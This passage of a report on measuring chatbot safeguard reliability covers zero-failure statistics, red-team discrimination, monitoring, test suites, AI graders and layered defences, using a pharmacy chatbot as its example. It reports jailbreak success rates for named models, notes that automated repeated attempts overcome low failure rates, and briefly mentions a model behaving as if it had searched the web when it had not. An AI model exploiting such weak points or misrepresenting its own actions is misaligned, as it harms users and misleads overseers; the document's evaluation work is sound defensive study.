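| 1 in 100 | 50 a day | 87% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 a day | 18% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 2 days | 2% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 20 days | 0.2% | 299,572 |

The morning of testing was worthwhile, because the staff would almost certainly have caught a bot that failed one time in 20. But each time the failure rate falls tenfold, they would need ten times as many tests to be equally sure of catching it.

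Engineers ran into this problem long before chatbots. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* applied the same formula to systems that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Seeing one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) cites evidence of rare faults in some large systems, where about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

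### The rule of three

The formula also gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean result. If we set the chance of a clean result at 5%, so that (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. In published series of keyhole operations, no patient had died or lost a limb because of damage to a major blood vessel. That record was still compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

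For the pharmacy, 3/200 is 1.5%, or 75 failures a day, so its clean result rules out only failure rates above that. The "95% confidence" usually attached to this limit means that if the true rate were 1.5% or more, a clean result would occur at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 1.5%.

The limit also applies separately to each kind of case. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule works for subgroups, such as patients of a particular age. If only 20 of the pharmacy's 200 prompts came from imagined customers in crisis, the crisis safeguard could be failing in about 14% of crisis conversations.

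Some statisticians object to using the rule at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people who have seen no events should use whatever else they know, because a deliberately pessimistic limit can mislead them when they use it in later decisions. Suppose another pharmacy chain had tested an almost identical bot and found 2 failures in 1,000 conversations. Adding the 200 clean prompts gives 2 in 1,200, or 0.17%, which is a much better estimate than 1.5%. The objection is sound when such evidence exists. A company that has none but has a launch date to meet will be tempted to make a favourable assumption, so it should publish that assumption alongside the limit.

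### Similar prompts count for less

An employee who is thinking about ibuprofen will send several questions about it, and if the bot gets the first one right, it will probably get the others right too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of prompts per tester and *r* is the correlation between the results of one tester's prompts. The correlation is 0 if one tester's results are no more alike than results from different testers, and 1 if they all pass or fail together.

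With *m* = 20 and *r* = 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, so the 200 prompts are equivalent to about 30 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 10% on the failure rate, or 500 failures a day. The chance of seeing at least one failure, if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, falls from 18% to 3%.

The 0.3 is invented, and the pharmacy can't work out the real value from a clean result, because there is no variation to measure when every prompt passes. The pharmacy would need an earlier test with some failures. Kaur (2026) warns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the correction is only approximate, but the direction of the error is certain, because correlated prompts make a clean result more likely at any given failure rate.

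Asking the same question repeatedly has a similar effect. The pharmacy's acceptance test would produce 1,800 replies about doses by asking 600 questions three times each. If the bot always gave the same answer to the same question, the repeats would add no information, and a clean result would put the limit at 0.5% instead of 0.17%.

Repeating a question does matter when answers vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, which produces a single answer per request, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1% and 27%. These models are much weaker than the ones most companies deploy, so the percentages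 may not carry over, but one good answer clearly doesn't show that a model will always answer that question well. The pharmacy should spend most of its effort on testing different questions, then repeat those where a wrong answer could kill someone.

### The evidential ceiling

A manager deciding whether to launch also needs to know how much a clean result should change her mind. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean result if the failure rate is too high, divided by the chance of one if the rate is acceptable. The manager multiplies her earlier odds that the rate is too high by this ratio, so a result with a ratio of 1 carries no information.

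Suppose a deployer considers a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 too high and 1 in 2,000 acceptable, and thinks the two equally likely. The chance of seeing no failures in 200 tests is 82% at the higher rate and 90% at the lower, a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. A clean result should therefore lower her belief in the higher rate only from 50% to 47.5%.

Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can change belief within a fixed testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, a clean result is the strongest possible evidence of safety, so its likelihood ratio sets the ceiling. Rescoring or summarising the same results cannot raise it.

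As the failure rate in question falls, the ratio for a clean result gets closer to 1. For any number of tests *n*, there is therefore a failure rate below which even a perfect score cannot meet a given standard. If the standard is only to halve the odds of the higher rate, and the acceptable rate is half the higher one, that boundary is about 1.4/*n*. For the pharmacy's 200 prompts, it is 0.7%, or 1 in 144. Kaur takes 100,000 independent tests as the most anyone could feasibly run, which puts the boundary at about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for rarer failures, the field should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

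The figure of 100,000 is an assumption about money and time. OpenAI has graded about 700,000 replies in a single study, and with that many independent tests, the boundary would be about 1 in 500,000. Testing always has a boundary, but a large provider's is thousands of times lower than the pharmacy's.

Halving the odds is also a weak standard for a safeguard that protects lives. If the manager thinks that launching an unsafe bot would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the bot is unsafe, a clean result has to cut those odds a hundredfold to justify a launch. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 tests if the rate in question is 1 in 100, and 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000.

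The same arithmetic gives some support to benchmarks, which Kaur defends against critics who consider them worthless. Of eight widely used test suites, seven have enough prompts that a model failing 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. None of the eight has enough prompts to do the same for a model failing 0.1% of the time. Comparing the failure rates of two versions of a product takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one version's rate. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each version. A pharmacy that reran its 200 prompts after an update would notice if a safeguard had largely stopped working, but would probably miss a doubling of the failure rate.

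### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Kaur shows that whether a tester learns more from a single failure than from a clean result depends on how many failures the tester should have expected. The table applies Kaur's formulas to 200 tests. The manager starts out undecided between two failure rates, and the percentages show how likely she thinks the higher one is after the tests.

| Rates she is choosing between | After no failures | After exactly one failure |
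|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 48% | 64% |
| 1 in 144 or 1 in 288 | 33% | 50% |
| 1 in 50 or 1 in 100 | 12% | 21% |

In the top row, failures are so rare that a clean result is unsurprising at either rate, while one failure shifts her belief a lot toward the higher rate. In the bottom row, she would expect four failures at the higher rate and two at the lower, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate, and seeing none is stronger evidence. In the middle row, a single failure doesn't change her belief.

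In one of Kaur's examples, with a failure rate of 1% and 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. Both results are evidence of safety, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures. The example does not mean that a company can cancel out a known failure with a clean test.

These calculations also concern only how often the bot fails. A dangerous answer that staff can reproduce still needs fixing, regardless of the failure rate.

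### Why attack success is a poor measure of a test

Kaur applies the same reasoning to red teaming, but counts attackers rather than prompts. A skilled attacker who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has carried out one test, because the prompts depend on each other. A second test requires starting again with a different attacker.

How much evidence a failed attack provides depends on how likely it was to succeed against an unsafe system and how likely it was to succeed against an acceptable one. If those probabilities are 90% and 10%, a failed attack lowers the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean results if an unsafe system fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one fails on 1 in 2,000.

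Now suppose that the attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 85% of the time against an acceptable one. Five failed attacks would cut the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of less than eight. The success rate against unsafe systems is the same in both cases, so a red team that reports only that rate has not shown that its failed attacks are evidence of safety. It also needs to show discrimination, the ability to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. For example, a team that counted any mention of a dose as a success would "break" nearly every pharmacy bot, safe or unsafe.

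These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. The pharmacy could estimate them by giving its testers two copies of the bot, one with its dose safeguards removed and one that pharmacists have checked at length, without saying which is which. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build deliberately unsafe models of this kind but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

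### What breaks the formulas

All of these results depend on test prompts resembling real conversations. If the bot gives wrong doses only in Polish and the staff test it only in English, 200,000 prompts would miss the problem just as 200 would. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The benchmarks consist of harmful requests, though, so they may still resemble what attackers send. Angell and colleagues found that even innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

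Tests can also be harder than real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 91% on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose cases that were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

Attackers invalidate the formulas in a different way, because *p* is an average and they look for the worst case. The detection formula also gives an attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts. A request that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000, so a low failure rate gives little protection against anyone who can automate the attempts.

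Finally, a clean result is good evidence only if the markers would have spotted a failure. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the markers notice only half of the dangerous replies, the pharmacy's limit doubles to 3%.

### Pooling results from many deployers

Deployers can get more tests by sharing their results. If 50 deployers each run 200 independent tests on the same safeguard and none sees a failure, together they have 10,000 clean tests. The rule of three then gives a limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, or one and a half failures a day at the pharmacy's volume. If the safeguard failed once in 1,000 conversations, they would be almost certain to see at least one failure.

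Pooling works only for a safeguard that all 50 use unchanged, such as a provider's self-harm filter at its default setting. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that testers cannot use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. The pooled limit of 0.03% is also an average, so the 10,000 clean tests are compatible with 49 perfect products and one that fails 1.5% of the time. The pharmacy's product may be that one, so its own limit is still 1.5% unless it can show that its configuration matches the others.

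Similar prompts also make a pool less informative. If each deployer's 200 prompts provide only as much information as 30 independent ones, the pool is equivalent to about 1,500 independent prompts and the limit rises to 0.2%. If all 50 deployers copy their prompts from the same list, the pool provides even less information.

The pool also has to include the failures. Suppose the shared safeguard fails once in 1,000 conversations. On average, nine of the 50 deployers will see a failure. If those nine complain privately to the provider and only the other 41 publish, readers will see 8,200 clean tests and calculate a limit of 0.037%, when the true rate is 0.1%. Deployers would therefore need to register their tests before running them, perhaps with a trade association.

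### Who can test for rare failures

A pharmacist who takes one minute per reply can mark 3,000 replies in 50 hours, so a large chain could realistically look for failures that occur once in 1,000 conversations. Marking would take 500 hours for failures that occur once in 10,000 conversations, and 5,000 hours for those that occur once in 100,000. Somewhere in that range, testing by an individual deployer stops being worthwhile.

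Providers can test at a larger scale than deployers can. In June 2026, OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, which describes a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to grade the replies. The study used about 1.3 million conversations in total. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 5.5 self-harm failures per 100,000 replies and later measured 3.7 in actual use. Their worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It was for how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

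The rate of 3.7 per 100,000, far lower than any the pharmacy could show, is a share of all replies, most of which had nothing to do with self-harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 50 in 100,000, contained signs of suicidal thinking. As a share of those 50, 3.7 failures would be about 7%. This is not a usable estimate, because the two figures come from different models and periods and do not count quite the same things. But a failure rate can look much lower when it is a share of all replies, so the pharmacy should ask any provider what its rate is a share of.

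Providers can also estimate rare failure rates from fewer samples by changing the model's internal activations, which a deployer using the model through an API cannot do. Angell and colleagues alter these activations so that the model gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from the altered model, then weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure rates of about 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many samples to do the same.

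In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely the model is to answer each test request harmfully, even if it never does so during the test. The highest of these probabilities rises fairly regularly as the number of requests grows, so the researchers can extend the trend to larger numbers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assumed that attackers do not adapt, so the method is better suited to predicting the effect of more requests than of more ingenious attacks.

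Even a provider cannot test for everything. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They also left out API traffic, so their results do not cover products like the pharmacy's.

Outside testers have no access to private conversations, but they can estimate failure rates from public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to predict failure rates in ChatGPT. Their predictions were wrong by a factor of about three on average. The predictions were much worse for failures involving tools and long tasks, which WildChat hardly contains.

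These points suggest that the provider should test for rare failures in the model and its standard filters, and that outsiders can check some of its figures. The deployer should test for failures that are common in its own configuration. Some rare failures arise only in the deployer's product, such as a misreading of one leaflet in one language. Probably nobody will find these before launch, because the provider never sees the leaflet and the pharmacy cannot run enough tests.

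### Live monitoring

After launch, the pharmacy gets 5,000 relevant conversations a day, 25 times as many as its staff tested. These conversations are the real traffic, so they include any attacks and the effects of any updates. If someone could read them all, a day with no failures would put the failure rate below 0.06%.

Nobody can read every reply. Suppose a pharmacist reads 100 a day, chosen at random. If 1 reply in 1,000 is a failure, she has about a 10% chance of seeing one each day, and she needs 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. By then, about 150 customers will have had a bad reply.

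The pharmacist would find failures much faster with software that picks out suspicious conversations. A filter that flags 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good replies would flag four or five real failures and about 50 false alarms each day. Reading the false alarms would be tedious, but she would find more failures in one day of reading those 55 conversations than in two months of reading 55 random ones a day. OpenAI describes the same tradeoff in its own monitoring and compares it to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The pharmacist would still need to read a small random sample to find out what the filter misses.

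Monitoring also has to continue because failure rates change. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more while one model was in use than when a new model replaced it, although system prompt changes may explain part of this.

Monitoring finds failures only after they have reached customers, but a gradual launch reduces the harm. The pharmacy could offer the bot to a small share of its website's visitors, so that it handles 100 relevant conversations a day, and have a pharmacist read every one before closing time. After 30 days she would have read 3,000. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, she would have the same 95% chance of seeing a failure as with random sampling after a full launch, but about three customers would have received a bad reply instead of 150. She could call the ones who had left a number.

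## What structured test suites add and what they miss

A structured test suite is a fixed, documented set of test cases with scoring rules, which experts can write in advance for other people to run. If this works, a pharmacy chain with no AI specialists could test its bot about as well as a company that has them, and the shortage of qualified outside testers would matter less. Suites do seem to help people find more failures, but judging the bot's replies or noticing which cases are missing takes more skill than running the suite.

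### How to build a suite

The authors start with a list of harm categories, such as wrong doses and badly handled crises. For each category they write base cases, which describe a situation and the reply it calls for. For example, when the customer who takes a blood thinner asks about ibuprofen, the bot should tell her to speak to a pharmacist before taking any.

They then vary each case. The customer might misspell the blood thinner, use its brand name, or mention it two messages before she asks about ibuprofen. None of this changes the right advice, so even a tester who knows nothing about medicines can tell that something is wrong if the bot's advice changes.

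Each case also needs a matched harmless request. Here, a customer whose only other tablet is vitamin C asks the same question, and the bot should give the ordinary dose. A bot that sends both customers to the pharmacist is probably avoiding all questions about ibuprofen.

A small suite for the pharmacy might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Category | Base cases | Versions of each | Matched harmless requests | A reply fails if it |
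|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult doses | 60 | 4 | 60 | states a dose that the leaflet warns against for that customer |
| Children's doses | 40 | 4 | 40 | states a dose without knowing the child's age, or the wrong dose for that age |
| Customers in crisis | 50 | 4 | 50 | omits the helpline number or the offer of a person |

The bot fails a harmless test case if it refuses the request. Running the suite's 750 cases three times, to allow for variation in the bot's answers, produces 2,250 replies. Marking them at one a minute would take more than 37 hours, so most deployers would want software to do the first round.

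The categories are slightly larger than IMDA suggests in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which gives 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. IMDA also wants deployers to set pass thresholds before testing, and to change them afterwards only with documented evidence. For high-stakes subjects such as self-harm, it sets the threshold at zero failures. The pharmacy's acceptance test would not meet that standard, because it allowed three failures in 300 crisis conversations.

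IMDA reasons that a team should fix known failures and retest until none remain. This is sensible, but passing the retest can be misleading, because staff can keep rewording the bot's instructions until those particular messages work. The pharmacy could instead require zero failures on cases its staff have seen and keep the 99% threshold for cases hidden from them.

### Evidence that structure helps

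The clearest experiment comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which predates today's chatbots and introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software one ability at a time. Eighteen people had two hours to find faults in a model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Six received no guidance, six received a list of abilities to test, such as handling negation or the order of events, and six received both the list and templates for generating many sentences from one pattern.

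| Average per person | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list accounted for most of the extra bugs people found. Adding the templates let people produce about 40 times as many cases per test, but they found less than one more bug each, a difference that could be chance with groups this small. For the pharmacy, this suggests getting the categories right before generating thousands of similar questions.

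Structured testing also helped people who already tested carefully. A Microsoft team that sold a service for judging whether text was positive or negative spent about five hours using CheckList. The team found many bugs that years of testing and customer complaints had not revealed.

But all 18 participants had at least the equivalent of a graduate course in language processing. They could also easily see whether the model was wrong, since most people can tell whether two questions mean the same thing. A cashier reading advice about blood thinners has neither that training nor an easy way to tell whether the advice is wrong.

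Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to the deployer's situation in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*. They asked 71 people to find failures in a shopping chatbot, with and without AI help. The help drew on prepared lists of eight kinds of failure and 12 attack strategies. One AI tool suggested messages to send, another flagged possible failures in the replies, and a third drafted the report. With this help, the average share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individuals tried a wider range of attacks.

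The study compared AI help with no AI help, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the prepared lists and how much from the model's ability to write good test messages. Participants often accepted the AI's verdicts and draft reports with few changes, so a deployer using such a tool might end up with a professional-looking report that nobody competent had checked.

The wording of testers' instructions matters too. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. They then gave an AI attacker 45 versions of real instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five open models. Instructions with examples were associated with more successful attacks, while those that defined the harm were associated with fewer. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions named a moderately specific harm than when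 they named a very broad or very specific one.

The pharmacy could easily act on the result by showing its testers examples of past failures and saving the detailed definitions for the people who mark the replies, though people may not respond to instructions as an AI attacker does. Feffer and colleagues also conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery", which applies even more strongly to a fixed suite. If the people who wrote the suite did not think of children's doses, running it more times will not reveal a problem with them.

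A fixed suite also can't use earlier results to choose the next test. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) compared automated tests chosen this way with random tests and with planned combinations of features. The guided tests found significantly more failures in most of 18 configurations. In one application running on GPT-4o, they found 152 failures, against 103 for random tests and 97 for the planned combinations.

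None of these experiments tested whether ordinary staff catch more safeguard failures with a ready-made suite than without one. The evidence supports using structure in general, but we can still only guess how far it makes up for missing expertise.

### Suites that a deployer can run

Two current options are Singapore's Starter Kit, which draws partly on the country's assurance pilot, and AILuminate, from the nonprofit industry consortium MLCommons.

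| | Starter Kit, version 1.0 | AILuminate safety benchmark, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **What it is** | Voluntary guidance on building and running a suite, with some ready-made tests | A ready-made suite with its own grades |
| **What it covers** | Inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and deliberate attacks | Twelve kinds of harmful content from general-purpose chatbots |
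| **Size** | Depends on the product | 12,000 public and 12,000 hidden prompts per language |
| **Pass mark** | The deployer sets it | Five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent" |
| **Main work for the deployer** | Choosing risks, writing cases and checking the marking | Connecting the product, or applying to MLCommons for a test |

Running the ready-made Starter Kit tests takes little skill. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains the steps in Moonshot, the foundation's free testing software. The user connects the product and an AI grader, picks a risk, chooses how many prompts to send and receives a grade from A to E. Because users choose the number of prompts, one company's A may rest on far less evidence than another's.

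The ready-made tests cover less than the guidance does. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists four risks and leaves out biased decisions, which IMDA says need tests specific to each product. Several benchmarks that IMDA recommends were still in development when it published version 1.0 in January 2026.

Two of IMDA's examples show what more thorough testing involves. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95%, so a chatbot could pass with 80 unsafe replies. However, GovTech, which runs Litmus, investigates even a single failure in the most serious categories. For a public health chatbot run by Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency, the testing firm AIDX used about 500 standard cases and 700 hostile ones. AIDX found that artificially generated prompts were not enough and that the tests had to include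 realistic user behaviour. Even Synapxe needed a specialist firm for this, and the pharmacy's bot carries similar risks.

Even good guidance can make testing look more conclusive than it is. In a footnote, IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts per category. The formula for tests that find no failures gives about 92,000 prompts, and 10,000 would have only a 63% chance of revealing at least one failure.

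AILuminate is much larger than any test suite the pharmacy could write. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 59,624 prompts and 109 tested models across the whole family of benchmarks. According to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, testers can run the suite on a complete system with its filters as well as on a bare model, so the pharmacy could run it on its own bot.

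An MLCommons grade of "Good" means a product gives between half and one and a half times as many violating replies as a reference system, so a buyer cannot learn from it how often the product fails. "Excellent" requires fewer than 0.1% violating replies, or fewer than 12 in 12,000. A product could give ten violating replies in that test, all of them to suicidal users, and still earn "Excellent" overall. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, and the pharmacy should read the one for suicide and self-harm first.

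A bot with a narrow purpose can also score well without being safe at its own job. Most of AILuminate's prompts have nothing to do with a pharmacy, so a bot that declines every unrelated request will pass them. The suite includes a category for specialised advice, but its prompts were written without access to the pharmacy's leaflets.

### Single messages and whole conversations

AILuminate tests one message and one reply at a time, although customers and attackers usually send more. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, measured how much this can matter. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security, and they tested 15 models with 30,090 single messages and 6,986 attacks made over several turns. The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 2% to 65% for single messages and from 8% to 88% over several turns. (The Next Web appears to have reported the second range as a result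 for biological weapons, but in Cisco's report it covers all the subjects tested.)

| Model | Single messages | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

A buyer who looked only at single-message results would have seen Nova 2 Lite fail about 12 times as often as GPT-5.4, but over several turns it failed about a third as often as GPT-5.4. All three Amazon models did better over several turns than with single messages, so a deployer can't assume that conversations are worse and just add a margin to the single-message failure rate.

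Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut the success rate over several turns by 45 percentage points. Suite results should therefore record such settings.

Conley and Chang deliberately included difficult prompts, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary customers' use. The two tests also used different material, which may explain part of each gap. Both tested base models without a deployer's instructions or filters, and providers have since released newer models. Cisco has an interest in showing that models need extra protection, but that doesn't explain the Amazon results, which point in the opposite direction.

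According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under normal use, but every model tested did worse when testers used hostile prompts. MLCommons's separate benchmark for such attacks is still in draft.

A suite can include conversations, as the pharmacy's does, but testers have to write the customer's second message before seeing the bot's first reply. If the bot asks how old the child is and the scripted reply is about another medicine, the test no longer resembles a real conversation. IMDA therefore recommends red teaming alongside fixed suites. In the Synapxe test, AIDX used an AI agent that chose each message after reading the last reply. The pharmacy could do the same, or add exploratory testing by its staff.

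### Cases that everyone has seen

Because published cases can end up in a model's training data, MLCommons keeps half of AILuminate's prompts hidden. KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs* reported that none of the models in the first round had advance knowledge of the prompts or access to the grader.

Testing a model through an API reveals even hidden prompts to the company that runs it, and the company could keep them unless an agreement forbids it. A deployer that runs the public half of the prompts has even less protection.

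The pharmacy can check for this problem by rewriting some public cases. If the bot fails 1% of the published crisis messages but 6% of newly written ones of similar difficulty, the pharmacy should rely on the 6% figure.

### When the grader is wrong

Large suites usually use another language model to grade the replies. IMDA warns that such graders can be inconsistent, can favour longer answers and may share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect.

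An AI grader may also refuse to score a harmful reply, much as a chatbot refuses a harmful request. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran automated attacks on two small, old open models with seven kinds of safeguard. Their grader refused to score 240 of 8,003 replies, and a second grader judged 167 of them to be harmful. Counting the refusals as safe would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.

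When the same grader judged a reply twice, its verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded also differed in 4.7% of pairs. One of the researchers read 618 replies, most of them difficult, without seeing the grades, and judged 494 harmful. The automated graders had judged only 402 harmful. They were too lenient on these replies, but one person's judgement of unusually hard cases can't establish a general error rate.

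The pharmacy should treat an ungraded reply as unresolved until a pharmacist or counsellor has read it. It should also be cautious about small improvements. If the bot's failure rate falls from 3% to 2% after an update, the whole drop may come from the grader rather than the bot.

Human markers also need the right expertise. MLCommons commissioned psychiatry specialists to assess replies about suicide and self-harm, because ordinary markers might not recognise an unacceptable reply. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes their method of judging each reply in light of how strongly the user's message suggests suicidal thinking. A suite can include a guide to this method, but someone at the deployer still has to apply it to replies that the suite's authors never saw.

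### Whether layers fail together

Suites often test one safeguard at a time. Multiplying the separate miss rates understates how many messages get past every safeguard if the safeguards tend to miss the same messages. Suppose the model's training misses 10% of crisis messages and the self-harm filter also misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of messages get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5% do. In general, if each safeguard misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that gets past both is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

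Such a correlation is plausible because some messages, such as one from a customer who writes that she is tired of everything, contain little for either layer to detect. If most of the messages they miss are like this, the filter adds much less protection than one would expect from its score alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed looked for correlated failures by attacking each safeguard separately and recording which of 100 harmful requests got through. The results for different safeguards were quite similar, but two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model were about as similar, with a correlation of 0.62. Much of the similarity arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. The study therefore shows neither that particular safeguards share weaknesses nor that they fail independently.

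The number of safeguards was a poor measure of protection. One safeguard, a separate model that screened requests and replies, cut attack success from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six made little or no measurable difference. Against a different automated attack, the screening model let 19% through. A deployer with seven safeguards might be depending on just one, and a suite that tested only the finished product would not show this. IMDA suggests switching off one component at a time in a test copy to see what each contributes.

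False refusals build up across layers too. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from tests of each safeguard alone that the whole stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but when they tested it, it refused 83%. The pharmacy should run its matched harmless requests through the complete bot, even if every layer has passed alone.

### Who should write, hold and refresh a suite?

Providers are best placed to write test cases about deliberate attacks. But a provider that also holds the test suite knows which questions its model will face, and could quietly drop the ones the model fails.

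If the pharmacy wrote the whole suite, it would probably leave out whatever its staff had overlooked in their first 200 prompts.

An industry body can spread the cost of developing tests and keep the test cases hidden from both developers and deployers. Some participants in Singapore's pilot asked for benchmarks for specific uses, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Few deployers could afford to develop one alone. An industry body can also have conflicts of interest. The MLCommons working group includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with universities and nonprofits. These companies know a lot about how models fail, but they also help define what counts as a failure by their own models.

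A regulator could make testing compulsory, but it would probably struggle to replace test cases as quickly as products and attacks change. It would do better to require companies to run a current suite and keep the results than to write the test cases itself.

The most promising arrangement for the pharmacy is a shared one. Its trade association would employ pharmacists and counsellors to write the cases on doses and crises, and would keep most of those cases hidden. Providers would contribute attack cases, and each chain would add questions from its own logs and complaints. The association could publish the conversations from past proficiency tests as practice material.

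It would have to refresh the scoring rules as well as the questions. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes how the developers of an early MLCommons suite listed the problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 people worked on those problems for AILuminate, and many more problems came to light in the following months.

The association should also publish what the hidden cases cover. Practitioners interviewed by Park and colleagues wanted to know which areas testers had examined and to be able to repeat successful attacks after a fix. With a public list of categories, languages and numbers of cases, a chain with many Polish-speaking customers could see that the suite had no cases in Polish and write its own.

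## Who is answerable in law and contract when a safeguard fails

A pharmacy chain has more reason to run a test suite if it must pay for the failures the suite would have caught. The law often makes the deployer pay, sometimes for faults only the provider could have found.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt then bought two flights at full price. The reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule, and Air Canada refused a refund, although one of its staff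 admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

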